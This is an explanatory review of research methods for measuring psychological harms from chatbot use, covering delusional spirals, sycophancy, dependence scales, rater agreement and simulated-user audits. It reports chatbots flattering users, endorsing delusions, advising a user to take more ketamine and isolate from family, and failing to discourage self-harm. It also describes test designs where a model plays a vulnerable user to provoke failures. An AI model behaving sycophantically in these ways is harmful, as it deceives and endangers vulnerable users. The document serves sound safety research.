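# Methods for measuring psychological and health harms to users of AI systems

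## What counts as harm to a user, and what a measurement has to show

People use chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI, for work, study, company and health advice, and some come to harm. Journalists, clinicians and families have described users whose delusions grew during long conversations, whose suicidal thoughts worsened, who came to depend on a chatbot and neglected the people around them, or who acted on bad medical advice. Researchers measure these harms with simulated users, company usage logs, chat histories that users donate, health records, surveys and randomised trials. These methods measure different things, so one can give an alarming result and another a reassuring one, and both can be correct.

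In a pattern that recurs in press reports, intense, emotional chatbot use coincides with grandiose or paranoid delusions, and the person stops coping with ordinary life (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*). For example, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that the universe was false and that he had to unplug his mind to get out. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut off his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) retells the case from The New York Times and cites the Human Line Project, a support group that has counted almost 300 similar cases.

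"Coincides" is a long way from "causes". Torres was taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of what is real. To call his breakdown harm caused by a chatbot, someone would have to establish five links in a chain:

1. What the model says. Did its replies endorse the false universe and recommend the drug?
2. How often people meet such replies. Was this one freak exchange, or what thousands of users get every day?
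3. What changes in the person. Did Torres grow more certain, sleep less, see fewer people?
4. Whether a health outcome follows. Did the change amount to an illness, an injury or a death, or did it pass?
5. Whether the chatbot caused it. Would the same thing have happened to him without it?

One man's chat history can show how often a problem occurred for him, but calculating a rate for a population requires a count of the people who use chatbots just as heavily and stay well. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of the literature on delusions linked to chatbot use, points out that nobody has that count. It also concludes that no reported case has established causation.

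Each method covers only some of the links between what a chatbot says and harm to a user. A simulated user is a language model told to play a person with a given condition, so a test with one shows what the chatbot says but not what happens to real users. Company logs can also show how often the chatbot says it, but they don't record what happens after the user closes the window. Donated chat logs show what a person wrote over weeks or months, but only for people who had a reason to donate. Health records contain the outcome but usually little of the conversation. Surveys measure self-reported habits and feelings. Randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance, are the best way to establish cause, but researchers can't ethically try to induce psychosis, so trials are limited to milder changes.

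*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) explicitly measures chatbot behaviours that could lead to harm, not the harm itself. It covers eight behaviours, including claiming to be conscious, claiming a human life history and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. Each behaviour had to have a plausible path to psychological harm, be defined narrowly enough to label reliably, and be visible in a single reply. The last condition makes the work practical, but it excludes anything that becomes visible only over many replies, which is how the reported delusions developed.

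The same reply can also affect people very differently. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Okoli and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental illness and classified their bad encounters with chatbots by 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 personal contexts. Their scheme also has fields for likelihood and timing, since an insult hurts at once while isolation builds slowly. They left these fields largely blank because likelihood and timing vary so much from person to person.

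### The harms researchers have described

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest overview of the field. A scoping review describes what researchers have studied without grading the quality of the studies. The team found 3,137 articles, kept 119 and assigned each a single topic.

| Topic | Papers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
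| General conceptual work | 32 | Argument and commentary |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 test chatbots' replies to written cases |
| Cognitive overreliance (letting a chatbot do one's thinking) | 15 | Mostly interviews and correlations, with 3 experiments |
| Dependence | 36 | 19 correlate questionnaire answers from one point in time |
| AI psychosis | 7 | 6 conceptual, 1 test with simulated users |

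The evidence is weaker for more severe harms. Diel and colleagues judge it strongest for cognitive overreliance, where experiments show people performing worse after handing tasks to a chatbot. They found one empirical paper on psychosis, and it involved no patients. Their search ended in November 2025, so it missed the chat-log and health-record studies of 2026.

The team listed 22 types of harm from the 32 conceptual papers alone and sorted them into five groups, with some types in more than one. The groups are direct psychiatric and psychological harm (suicidality, psychosis, manipulation); behavioural and relational harm (dependence, stunted social development in children); cognitive and educational harm; safety failures in chatbot output (false information, bias, flattery); and governance, privacy and structural risks (weak data protection, lack of regulation, sudden shutdown of a service).

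Safety failures and governance risks are possible causes of harm to health rather than harms themselves, and Diel and colleagues describe them that way. The three items that the conceptual papers mention most often all come from these two groups: data security in 13 papers, and false information and bias in 12 each. These counts reflect what worries academics and do not rank the injuries users suffer. It was also hard to decide which papers fell within the subject. Screeners disagreed about 78 papers, and for 43 of those they disagreed about whether the paper was mainly about harm to mental health.

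### Sycophancy, delusion and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It comes largely from training, because developers adjust models towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Augustin and colleagues warn that writers use the word variously for endorsing a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's mood. Two studies that report a rate of sycophancy may therefore have counted different behaviour. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) counted replies that ascribed grand significance to the user, which made up 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in their participants' logs. They also counted reflective summaries, at 36.3%, but good counsellors often use these too, and whether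 a summary does harm depends on what it summarises.

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence, so a belief that is merely wrong or eccentric does not qualify. AI-associated delusions are delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The term also fits the cases loosely, because Olisaeloka and colleagues note that hallucinations and disordered thinking appear far less often in the accounts than delusions do. (In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. AI researchers use the same word for false information that a model states with confidence.) Delusions have long featured technology, including radio, television and satellites. So a chatbot might trigger a delusion, amplify one that was already forming, or just supply its subject matter, and it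 has done harm only in the first two cases.

Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, duties or well-being, and this displacement makes it a harm. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one; Diel and colleagues include the study in their review. Such grief shows a strong attachment but not that the attachment had displaced anything, and some users experience such bonds as good for them.

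### The feedback loop

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism by which a chatbot's replies could change a user. Folie à deux is the psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In the proposed mechanism, a user first voices a suspicion, such as that colleagues are shutting them out. Because its training favours agreement, the chatbot replies as though the suspicion were reasonable. Like most people, the user gives extra weight to whatever confirms a belief, so they take the reply for an independent opinion and state the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so the firmer statement shapes the next reply, and the cycle repeats. A lonely user has fewer people to interrupt the cycle, and someone with psychosis may need less evidence to become certain.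 Augustin and colleagues accept this dynamic but treat the psychiatric name as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to share.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation opened with a worry about a missed lunch invitation and ran for ten turns. A third copy scored every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, the user's score predicted the chatbot's next score (a coefficient of 0.45, where zero would mean no influence), and the chatbot's score predicted the user's next score (0.37).

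This chatbot drifts towards paranoia when the text it is given is paranoid. The study did not test the chatbot's effect on a person, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, because no person took part. A language model played the frightened user, and it will tend to continue in whatever tone the conversation has taken, which is the same tendency under study. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to feed the paranoia. The conversations lasted only ten turns, whereas one man in the press accounts had spent over 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

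Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modeled the user mathematically, as an ideal reasoner who starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and revises that figure by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever report will most strengthen the user's opinion, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. The team ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened at π = 0, was significantly more common at π = 0.1, and happened half the time at π = 1. Restricting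 the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate but did not eliminate the effect, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user about flattery also lowered the rate, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 it stayed above that of an honest chatbot.

In principle, then, the loop can occur even if the user is neither gullible nor ill. It is much less clear how far this applies to real people, because the simulated user's only source of evidence is the chatbot, and most people have others.

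*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed chat logs between chatbots and real people who had voiced delusions to them. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each side's messages could influence the other's. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the fit far worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). This is the best support among these studies for a feedback loop between user and chatbot, but it doesn't establish causation. A worsening illness would affect both sides of a conversation, and that alone could make the chatbot's last message a good predictor of the user's next one.

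### Rates, errors and rival causes

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition in a given period. For coeliac disease it is about 1%. Suppose a blood test for the disease has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it detects 90 of every 100 people who have it, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it gives a negative result for 95 of every 100 who don't. Among 10,000 people, the test would detect 90 of the 100 who have the disease and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Precision is the share of flags that are true cases, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

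A test's precision falls sharply as the condition it detects gets rarer. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users. At that prevalence, only about one in every 80 of this test's flags would be correct. The same problem arises when a program searches conversations for rare harms.

Prevalence also depends on who is counted. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and found that AI-induced psychosis was rare overall but most common in people having their first episode of psychosis. A rate from first-episode patients would be badly misleading if applied to the general public.

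Confounding occurs when two things are linked because something else affects both. Coffee drinking was once linked to lung cancer because coffee drinkers were more likely to smoke. Loneliness could similarly confound a link between chatbot use and illness if it both drives people to chatbots and makes them ill. Confounding also affects single cases. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, during long chatbot sessions, that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her logs show that the chatbot encouraged her, but she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

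Poor mental health can also lead to heavier AI use, rather than the other way around. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the possibility that people in the early stages of psychosis seek out AI companions, which would make heavy use a symptom. There is some evidence that dependence on chatbots can likewise follow from poor mental health. In a study that Diel and colleagues cite, researchers surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

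## Turning a harm into something that can be scored

The survey of adolescents measured dependence on chatbots with a questionnaire that the researchers had adapted from one about smartphone addiction, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies of problematic AI use. If those questions don't capture dependence on chatbots, the survey's findings are in doubt.

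Researchers turn a harm into a score in three main ways. They can give users a questionnaire, have a clinician assess them using a rating scale or diagnostic criteria, or have raters apply written rules to text, such as chat messages or a chatbot's replies.

### Questionnaires and clinical scales

The two chatbot items in this table come from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial that adapted both scales.

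| Instrument | Who scores it | Sample item | Range and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items | User | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | 20 to 80; higher is lonelier |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | User | Number of relatives the person sees or hears from each month | 0 to 30; below 12 suggests a risk of isolation |
| Affective dependence, 5 items | User | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." | 1 to 5 per item; higher is more attached |
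| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | User | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot." | 11 to 44; higher is more problematic |
| PHQ-9 (depression), 9 items | User | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 0 to 27; 10 or more usually calls for a fuller assessment |
| PANSS (psychosis), 30 items | Trained clinician | Delusions, from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme) | 30 to 210; higher is more severe |

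The UCLA scale measures how lonely someone feels, while the Lubben scale counts the people they are in touch with and can rely on. Someone can therefore score as lonely without being isolated, or as isolated without being lonely. Psychologists wrote the affective dependence scale about partners, which explains its odd item about needing the chatbot more than other people need theirs. Its five items measure attachment and don't mention neglected friends or duties, so a study of emotional dependence also needs a way to detect whether the chatbot is displacing these, such as checking whether users' Lubben scores fall.

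The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, and each symptom scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A user who sleeps badly, feels tired and has no appetite nearly every day scores 9 without reporting any sadness, so weeks of late-night chatbot sessions could bring someone close to the usual threshold. The last item concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, and a clinician would follow up a positive answer whatever the total score.

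Self-report works poorly for delusions because a person who is certain of a false belief won't list it as a symptom. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) therefore relies on a clinician's interview with the patient and on what family or staff have seen. Its total score can understate the severity of cases like those reported in the press. A user convinced that he and a chatbot have overturned physics might score 6 on delusions, 6 on grandiosity, and 1 on each of the other 28 items. His total would be 40, only ten points higher than that of someone with no symptoms.

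### Do dependence scales measure more than heavy use?

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is based on internet gaming disorder, which the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, lists as a condition needing further study. The proposed diagnosis requires five of nine signs within a year, including preoccupation, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, lying about use and playing to escape a bad mood. Yu and colleagues wrote 11 statements about ChatGPT based on these signs and tested them on 1,040 Taiwanese adults, according to the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. The review lists at least seven such instruments. Other researchers have adapted scales for social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. Dagnino and colleagues object that most of these scales rest on the assumption that AI use works like an addiction, which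 is what needs to be tested.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment to call a behaviour addictive, and that the research on chatbots doesn't provide it. On this view, the addiction scales relabel heavy users of a new tool as addicts.

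Recent validation studies mostly don't address this objection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, built a 20-item scale for Chinese students with four parts: uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impacts. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version*, gave 387 regular users a translated scale that separates instrumental dependence (needing the tool for tasks) from relational dependence (needing it for company). After they dropped one item, the answers fell into those two clusters, with a fit of 0.993 on an index where 1 is perfect. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) validates a Spanish translation of the same scale. Good fit means that people who agree with one relational statement tend to agree with the others. A well-made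 questionnaire about enthusiasm for gardening could pass the same test, so good fit doesn't show that high scorers are unwell.

Diel and colleagues found that nobody had compared any measure of AI dependence with clinical judgement. Without that comparison, thresholds are arbitrary. In one study that they cite, the researchers' own questionnaire classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, which could mean that a disorder is widespread or just that the product is popular. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* sets "high" at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of its sample would count as high even if nobody had a problem. Its developers say that the scale is not a diagnostic tool. Papers can also interpret the same scale differently. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University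 Students* treats an eight-item scale as a measure of psychological and behavioural dependence, whereas *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* interprets scores on the same scale as degree of reliance and explicitly not as addiction.

Some scale items measure harm better than others. Dagnino and colleagues found one dependence scale that includes "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which may just mean that the respondent finds it useful. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, which concerns engagement at work, includes feeling anxious and upset when AI is unavailable, a fairly reasonable reaction for someone whose job depends on it. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has better items, covering lost sleep, abandoned interests and hiding one's use from family. But users who report these harms can get the same total as users who don't.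 A user who strongly agrees with those three items and with having failed to cut down, and strongly disagrees with the rest, scores 23. A user who strongly agrees only that they think about the chatbot constantly, open it without meaning to, spend increasing time on it and turn to it when anxious also scores 23. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises the same problem with single totals on social media scales.

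Some evidence suggests that the scale measures more than heavy use. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI. Those with stronger motives of any kind had more problematic use later, and using AI for emotional purposes explained much more of that link than frequency of use did. If the scale measured only heavy use, frequency should have explained more of it. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which did test how well the nine gaming criteria fit AI use, likewise concluded that emotion drives the problem more than functional reliance does.

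I would put more weight on the result from Suh and colleagues if their questionnaire had been different.

 

The questionnaire kept an item about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. This is nearly the same thing as emotional use, so part of the link between emotional use and the questionnaire score was built into the measure. The questionnaire also left out withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down, the items that bear most directly on impaired control, because another questionnaire in the survey covered them.

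The objection therefore holds for the word "addiction" and for the thresholds, but not for every item. Shen (2026) agrees that treating everyday behaviour as illness is a danger, but warns that real problems could also go undiagnosed. Clinicians could settle much of this dispute by interviewing high and low scorers without knowing their scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

When the material is text, a codebook defines the labels and raters apply them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians read 185 reports of harm and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Before a third rater settled disagreements, the pairs agreed on 93.5% of reports about harm to others and on 70.8% about delusions.

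The first figure looks far better, but hardly any reports mentioned harm to others. Two raters who marked "not mentioned" nearly every time would agree nearly every time, even without reading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. If there were only two labels and each rater marked 5% of reports "present", they would match by chance 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. Morrin and colleagues give the observed agreement and kappa for each feature, and the chance figures follow from those:

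- Harm to others: (0.935 − 0.911) / (1 − 0.911) = 0.27
- Delusions: (0.708 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.52

For harm to others, chance would produce about 91% agreement, and the raters achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance. For delusions, chance agreement was lower, at about 39%, because the raters spread their answers over more of the four labels, and they achieved about half of the possible improvement. The pairs of raters disagreed about harm to others in 12 reports, and the final coding found it in only five.

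Kappa can be high even when a harm is rare. Four reports described a death by suicide, which is hard to misread, and the raters agreed on every report, for a kappa of 1.00. But with so few cases, changing one or two labels can move kappa a long way, so the 0.27 is imprecise. OpenAI reports 71 to 77% agreement among its clinicians, which is hard to judge without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance.

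### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Rating the quality of a chatbot's reply takes more judgement than spotting a death in a report. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) recruited three certified psychiatrists with between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. Rater A treats children and adolescents, Rater B treats adults, and Rater C treats both.

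The team wrote messages from imaginary users at three levels of severity and three of directness, covering risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. After a 90-minute session of practice and discussion, the psychiatrists separately scored all 360 replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without knowing which model had written them. They scored eight qualities: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness and "boundaries" (how clearly the reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help).

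Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between replies. By convention, anything under 0.40 is poor. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.269 when pooled. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. In the DSM-5 field trials, which Jafari and colleagues cite, kappa, another measure of agreement, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

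The three raters disagreed most on some of the most dangerous material. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

Was this noise? Random error would leave the three raters with similar averages, and they were far apart on some qualities:

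| Average score | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of harm (5 = no foreseeable harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists gave reasons consistent with the differences in their scores. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and tended to pass those that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Rater C stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4 on boundaries. Averaging a 2 and a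 4 gives a 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy reply, a judgment neither psychiatrist had made.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they hold different clinical principles, and that more training wouldn't change this. Their case is strong for boundaries, although the rubric added to the disagreement by combining whether a reply states its limits with whether it recommends professional care. With a separate yes-or-no item for each, the psychiatrists might have agreed almost perfectly on what each reply contained and disagreed only about what it should contain.

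The case is weaker for harm. A 5 on the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C's high harm scores should mean that C saw the least danger. The paper instead treats them as a sign that C saw the most, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. Most harm scores were also near the top of the scale, and this limited variation can lower the correlation even when raters' scores are close, much as rarity lowers kappa. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent they would have been if they had scored the replies again.

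### What experts count as sycophancy

Adding raters makes the average score more reliable. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For the three psychiatrists, reliability rises from 0.269 for a single rater to 0.525 for their average. The average of nine such psychiatrists would have a reliability above 0.75, which counts as excellent, even though the nine could disagree about disclaimers as much as the three did.

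*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on a larger scale. In the study, 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related topics rated 24 short descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, and the reliability of the panel's average ratings was 0.960, as the formula gives for 106 raters. Another panel of that size would probably rank the behaviours in much the same order, but any two experts could easily disagree about one of them. However, 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems.

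The experts gave their highest rating to a chatbot that abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They also recognised subtler ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as selective evidence, which averaged 1.20 against 1.13 for open agreement. For behaviour directed at the user as a person, open forms such as unwarranted praise averaged 1.15, but subtle ones, such as a deferential tone or leaving out feedback that might hurt, averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. Researchers have also studied these subtle forms less. Of 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open capitulation on facts and 5 covered replies that subtly put the user's emotional comfort first. Such replies may matter more than capitulation on facts for someone who is lonely or in crisis.

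These choices can reverse a result. Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give way to factual challenges, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures sycophancy in conversations with no right answer, with either people or language models as raters. It scores facets of sycophancy separately. One facet, excitement, is associated with a more favourable view of the chatbot, so users' complaints would be a poor guide to how often this facet occurs.

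## Testing chatbots with simulated users

Users' complaints miss some harmful replies, so researchers also go looking for them with simulated users, which put no patient at risk.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations of this kind. Their method, SIM-VAIL, has five steps:

1. Write the profiles. Three psychiatrists paired five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, making 30 profiles. The user might want agreement with a distorted belief, reassurance, closeness, approval for a risky action, help in playing down symptoms, or admiration for an extreme state of mind.
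2. Have a model play the person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives one profile and writes the user's messages, fitting each to the chatbot's last reply. Its instructions are to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a failure, without asking outright for step-by-step help with anything dangerous.
3. Record the chatbot's replies. A conversation lasts up to ten exchanges and ends early if the model playing the user decides that the chatbot has failed. Nine chatbots each talked to every profile three times, which produced 6,329 exchanges.
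4. Score the replies. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores replies against a written rubric, rates each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. Thirteen of them bear on mental health, including overall concern, therapeutic quality, reinforcing false beliefs, inviting dependence, supporting risky actions, inappropriate medical advice and stigma. A second judge model rates each exchange on its own.
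5. Compare the scores with clinicians' ratings. Here, 27 doctors rated a sample of exchanges without seeing the judge's scores.

### Which users and which chatbots

Simulated users with psychosis and mania received the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) received the least concerning. Scores were worst when users sought admiration for an extreme state, closeness, or approval for something risky, and mildest when they sought reassurance. Replies to users with OCD were mostly safe, except when those users wanted closeness or help with a risky plan. When the team replaced these simulated users with a psychologically healthy adult who had the same six aims, the scores fell.

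Weilnhammer and colleagues explain this by proposing that a chatbot does harm when an otherwise supportive behavior reinforces whatever sustains the user's illness. For example, encouragement suits a nervous job applicant but can intensify mania.

In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the paper, one reviewer questioned whether all these replies should count as failures. The reviewer pointed out that most people would also reassure a friend with OCD, not knowing that reassurance can maintain the disorder, and that good therapy for psychosis includes treating unusual experiences as normal. The team replied that chatbots are always available and users often treat them as authorities, so matching an untrained friend isn't good enough.

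The nine chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average for overall concern, 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 was worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for Grok.

Claude's lead is less certain than it appears, because the same model also played the user and Anthropic models judged the replies. When the team used GPT-5 for both roles, Claude's average rose to 1.90. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but GPT-5's score came from the Anthropic judge, and the team didn't rerun the other eight chatbots with GPT-5 as the judge. In a separate check, each of four judge models scored its own replies more leniently than the other judges did.

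These figures don't estimate how often real users receive such replies, because the simulated users were trying to provoke them. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor". That is a fair description of the range of failures, since 30 profiles can't cover every kind of patient, but not of their frequency, which could be far lower among people who aren't trying to make a chatbot fail.

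### How good is the judge?

The 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. They said the simulated user's message read as genuine in 44% of ratings, was broadly plausible in 36%, and was clearly artificial in only 1%. The judge's scores for how harmful the chatbot's reply was correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, while the scores of two doctors rating the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

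The correlation of 0.41 between two doctors is easier to beat than it seems, because both doctors' ratings contain error, whereas a perfectly consistent judge would add none. If the doctors' errors are independent, a judge that always gave the average rating of a huge panel of doctors would correlate with any one of them at √0.41, or 0.64. The actual judge's 0.49 is about three quarters of that, so it follows the doctors' shared view reasonably well but misses a good deal of it.

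The doctors were also not ideal raters, since of the ten who gave a specialty, six were general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. More importantly, each saw only single exchanges, so their ratings can't confirm that harm builds up over a conversation. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored whole conversations and agreed well with the judge (an intraclass correlation of 0.73), but had also helped to write the profiles. The journal's editors had asked for the larger group because one assessor wasn't enough.

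### Single replies and whole conversations

Most tests of chatbots score one reply, or the last reply in a short script. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that this misses how harm develops. Clinicians see users drift over days or weeks, sleeping less and seeing fewer people, sometimes without a single alarming message. A score for the last reply can't show when the chatbot first endorsed a belief, or whether it later corrected itself. Examiners of trainee doctors watch a whole interview with an actor, and Morrin and colleagues want chatbot tests to cover whole conversations too. They propose scoring every turn, recording when safety messages appear and whether they persist, and checking short tests against much longer conversations.

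Au Yeung also helped build psychosis-bench, an early test of this kind introduced in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). Each scenario has 12 scripted user messages in four phases. In turns 4 to 6 the user begins to voice delusional ideas, and in turns 7 to 9 the ideas harden and the user starts to shut other people out. A judge model scores each reply for confirming the delusion (0 if it grounds the user in reality, 1 if it perpetuates the delusion, 2 if it amplifies it) and for enabling harm, also from 0 to 2. It also counts safety interventions. Two chatbots with the same average score can behave very differently if one pushes back at turn 4 and the other only at turn 11.

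SIM-VAIL's results support using longer tests. Concern rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations went wrong almost at once, others slowly, and in some the chatbot recovered. The results offer less support for having the judge read the whole conversation at once. The average rating of individual exchanges correlated at 0.87 with the rating of the whole conversation, so judging one exchange at a time lost fairly little information, as long as the exchanges came from an actual multi-turn conversation.

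A team at MIT found nearly the opposite trend. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, took 18 reported cases of severe harm and had GPT-5 turn them into 2,160 scenarios that varied the person's age, gender and income. GPT-5 then wrote each user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how the condition gets worse. Four chatbots replied, and GPT-5-mini labelled each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or making no difference. It labelled 37% as worsening it. But leaving aside the neutral ones, the share of helpful replies rose from 52% in the first clinical stage to 65% in the fourth. (It dropped again in a fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had.)

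The difference probably lies in the simulated users. The MIT users become more explicit at every stage, and chatbots handle an open crisis better than a hint of one. SIM-VAIL's users stay indirect and keep building on whatever the chatbot has failed to challenge. Whether chatbots get worse in long conversations therefore depends on what the person says.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation history by holding the user's words fixed and changing only how many earlier messages from the same transcript the chatbot was given. It used 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had reported harm. The chatbot under test generated a reply to each user message, but the conversation then continued from the original transcript, so the chatbot's own replies never entered it. With 350 more messages of history, failures to discourage self-harm after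 a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, although only stretches with that much conversation before them could be included in the longer condition. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for how often the original chatbot had already behaved that way.

This is better evidence that conversation history matters than a rising curve in a simulation. One weakness is that the chatbot being tested continues a conversation in which another chatbot has already gone wrong, and it might never have reached that point by itself.

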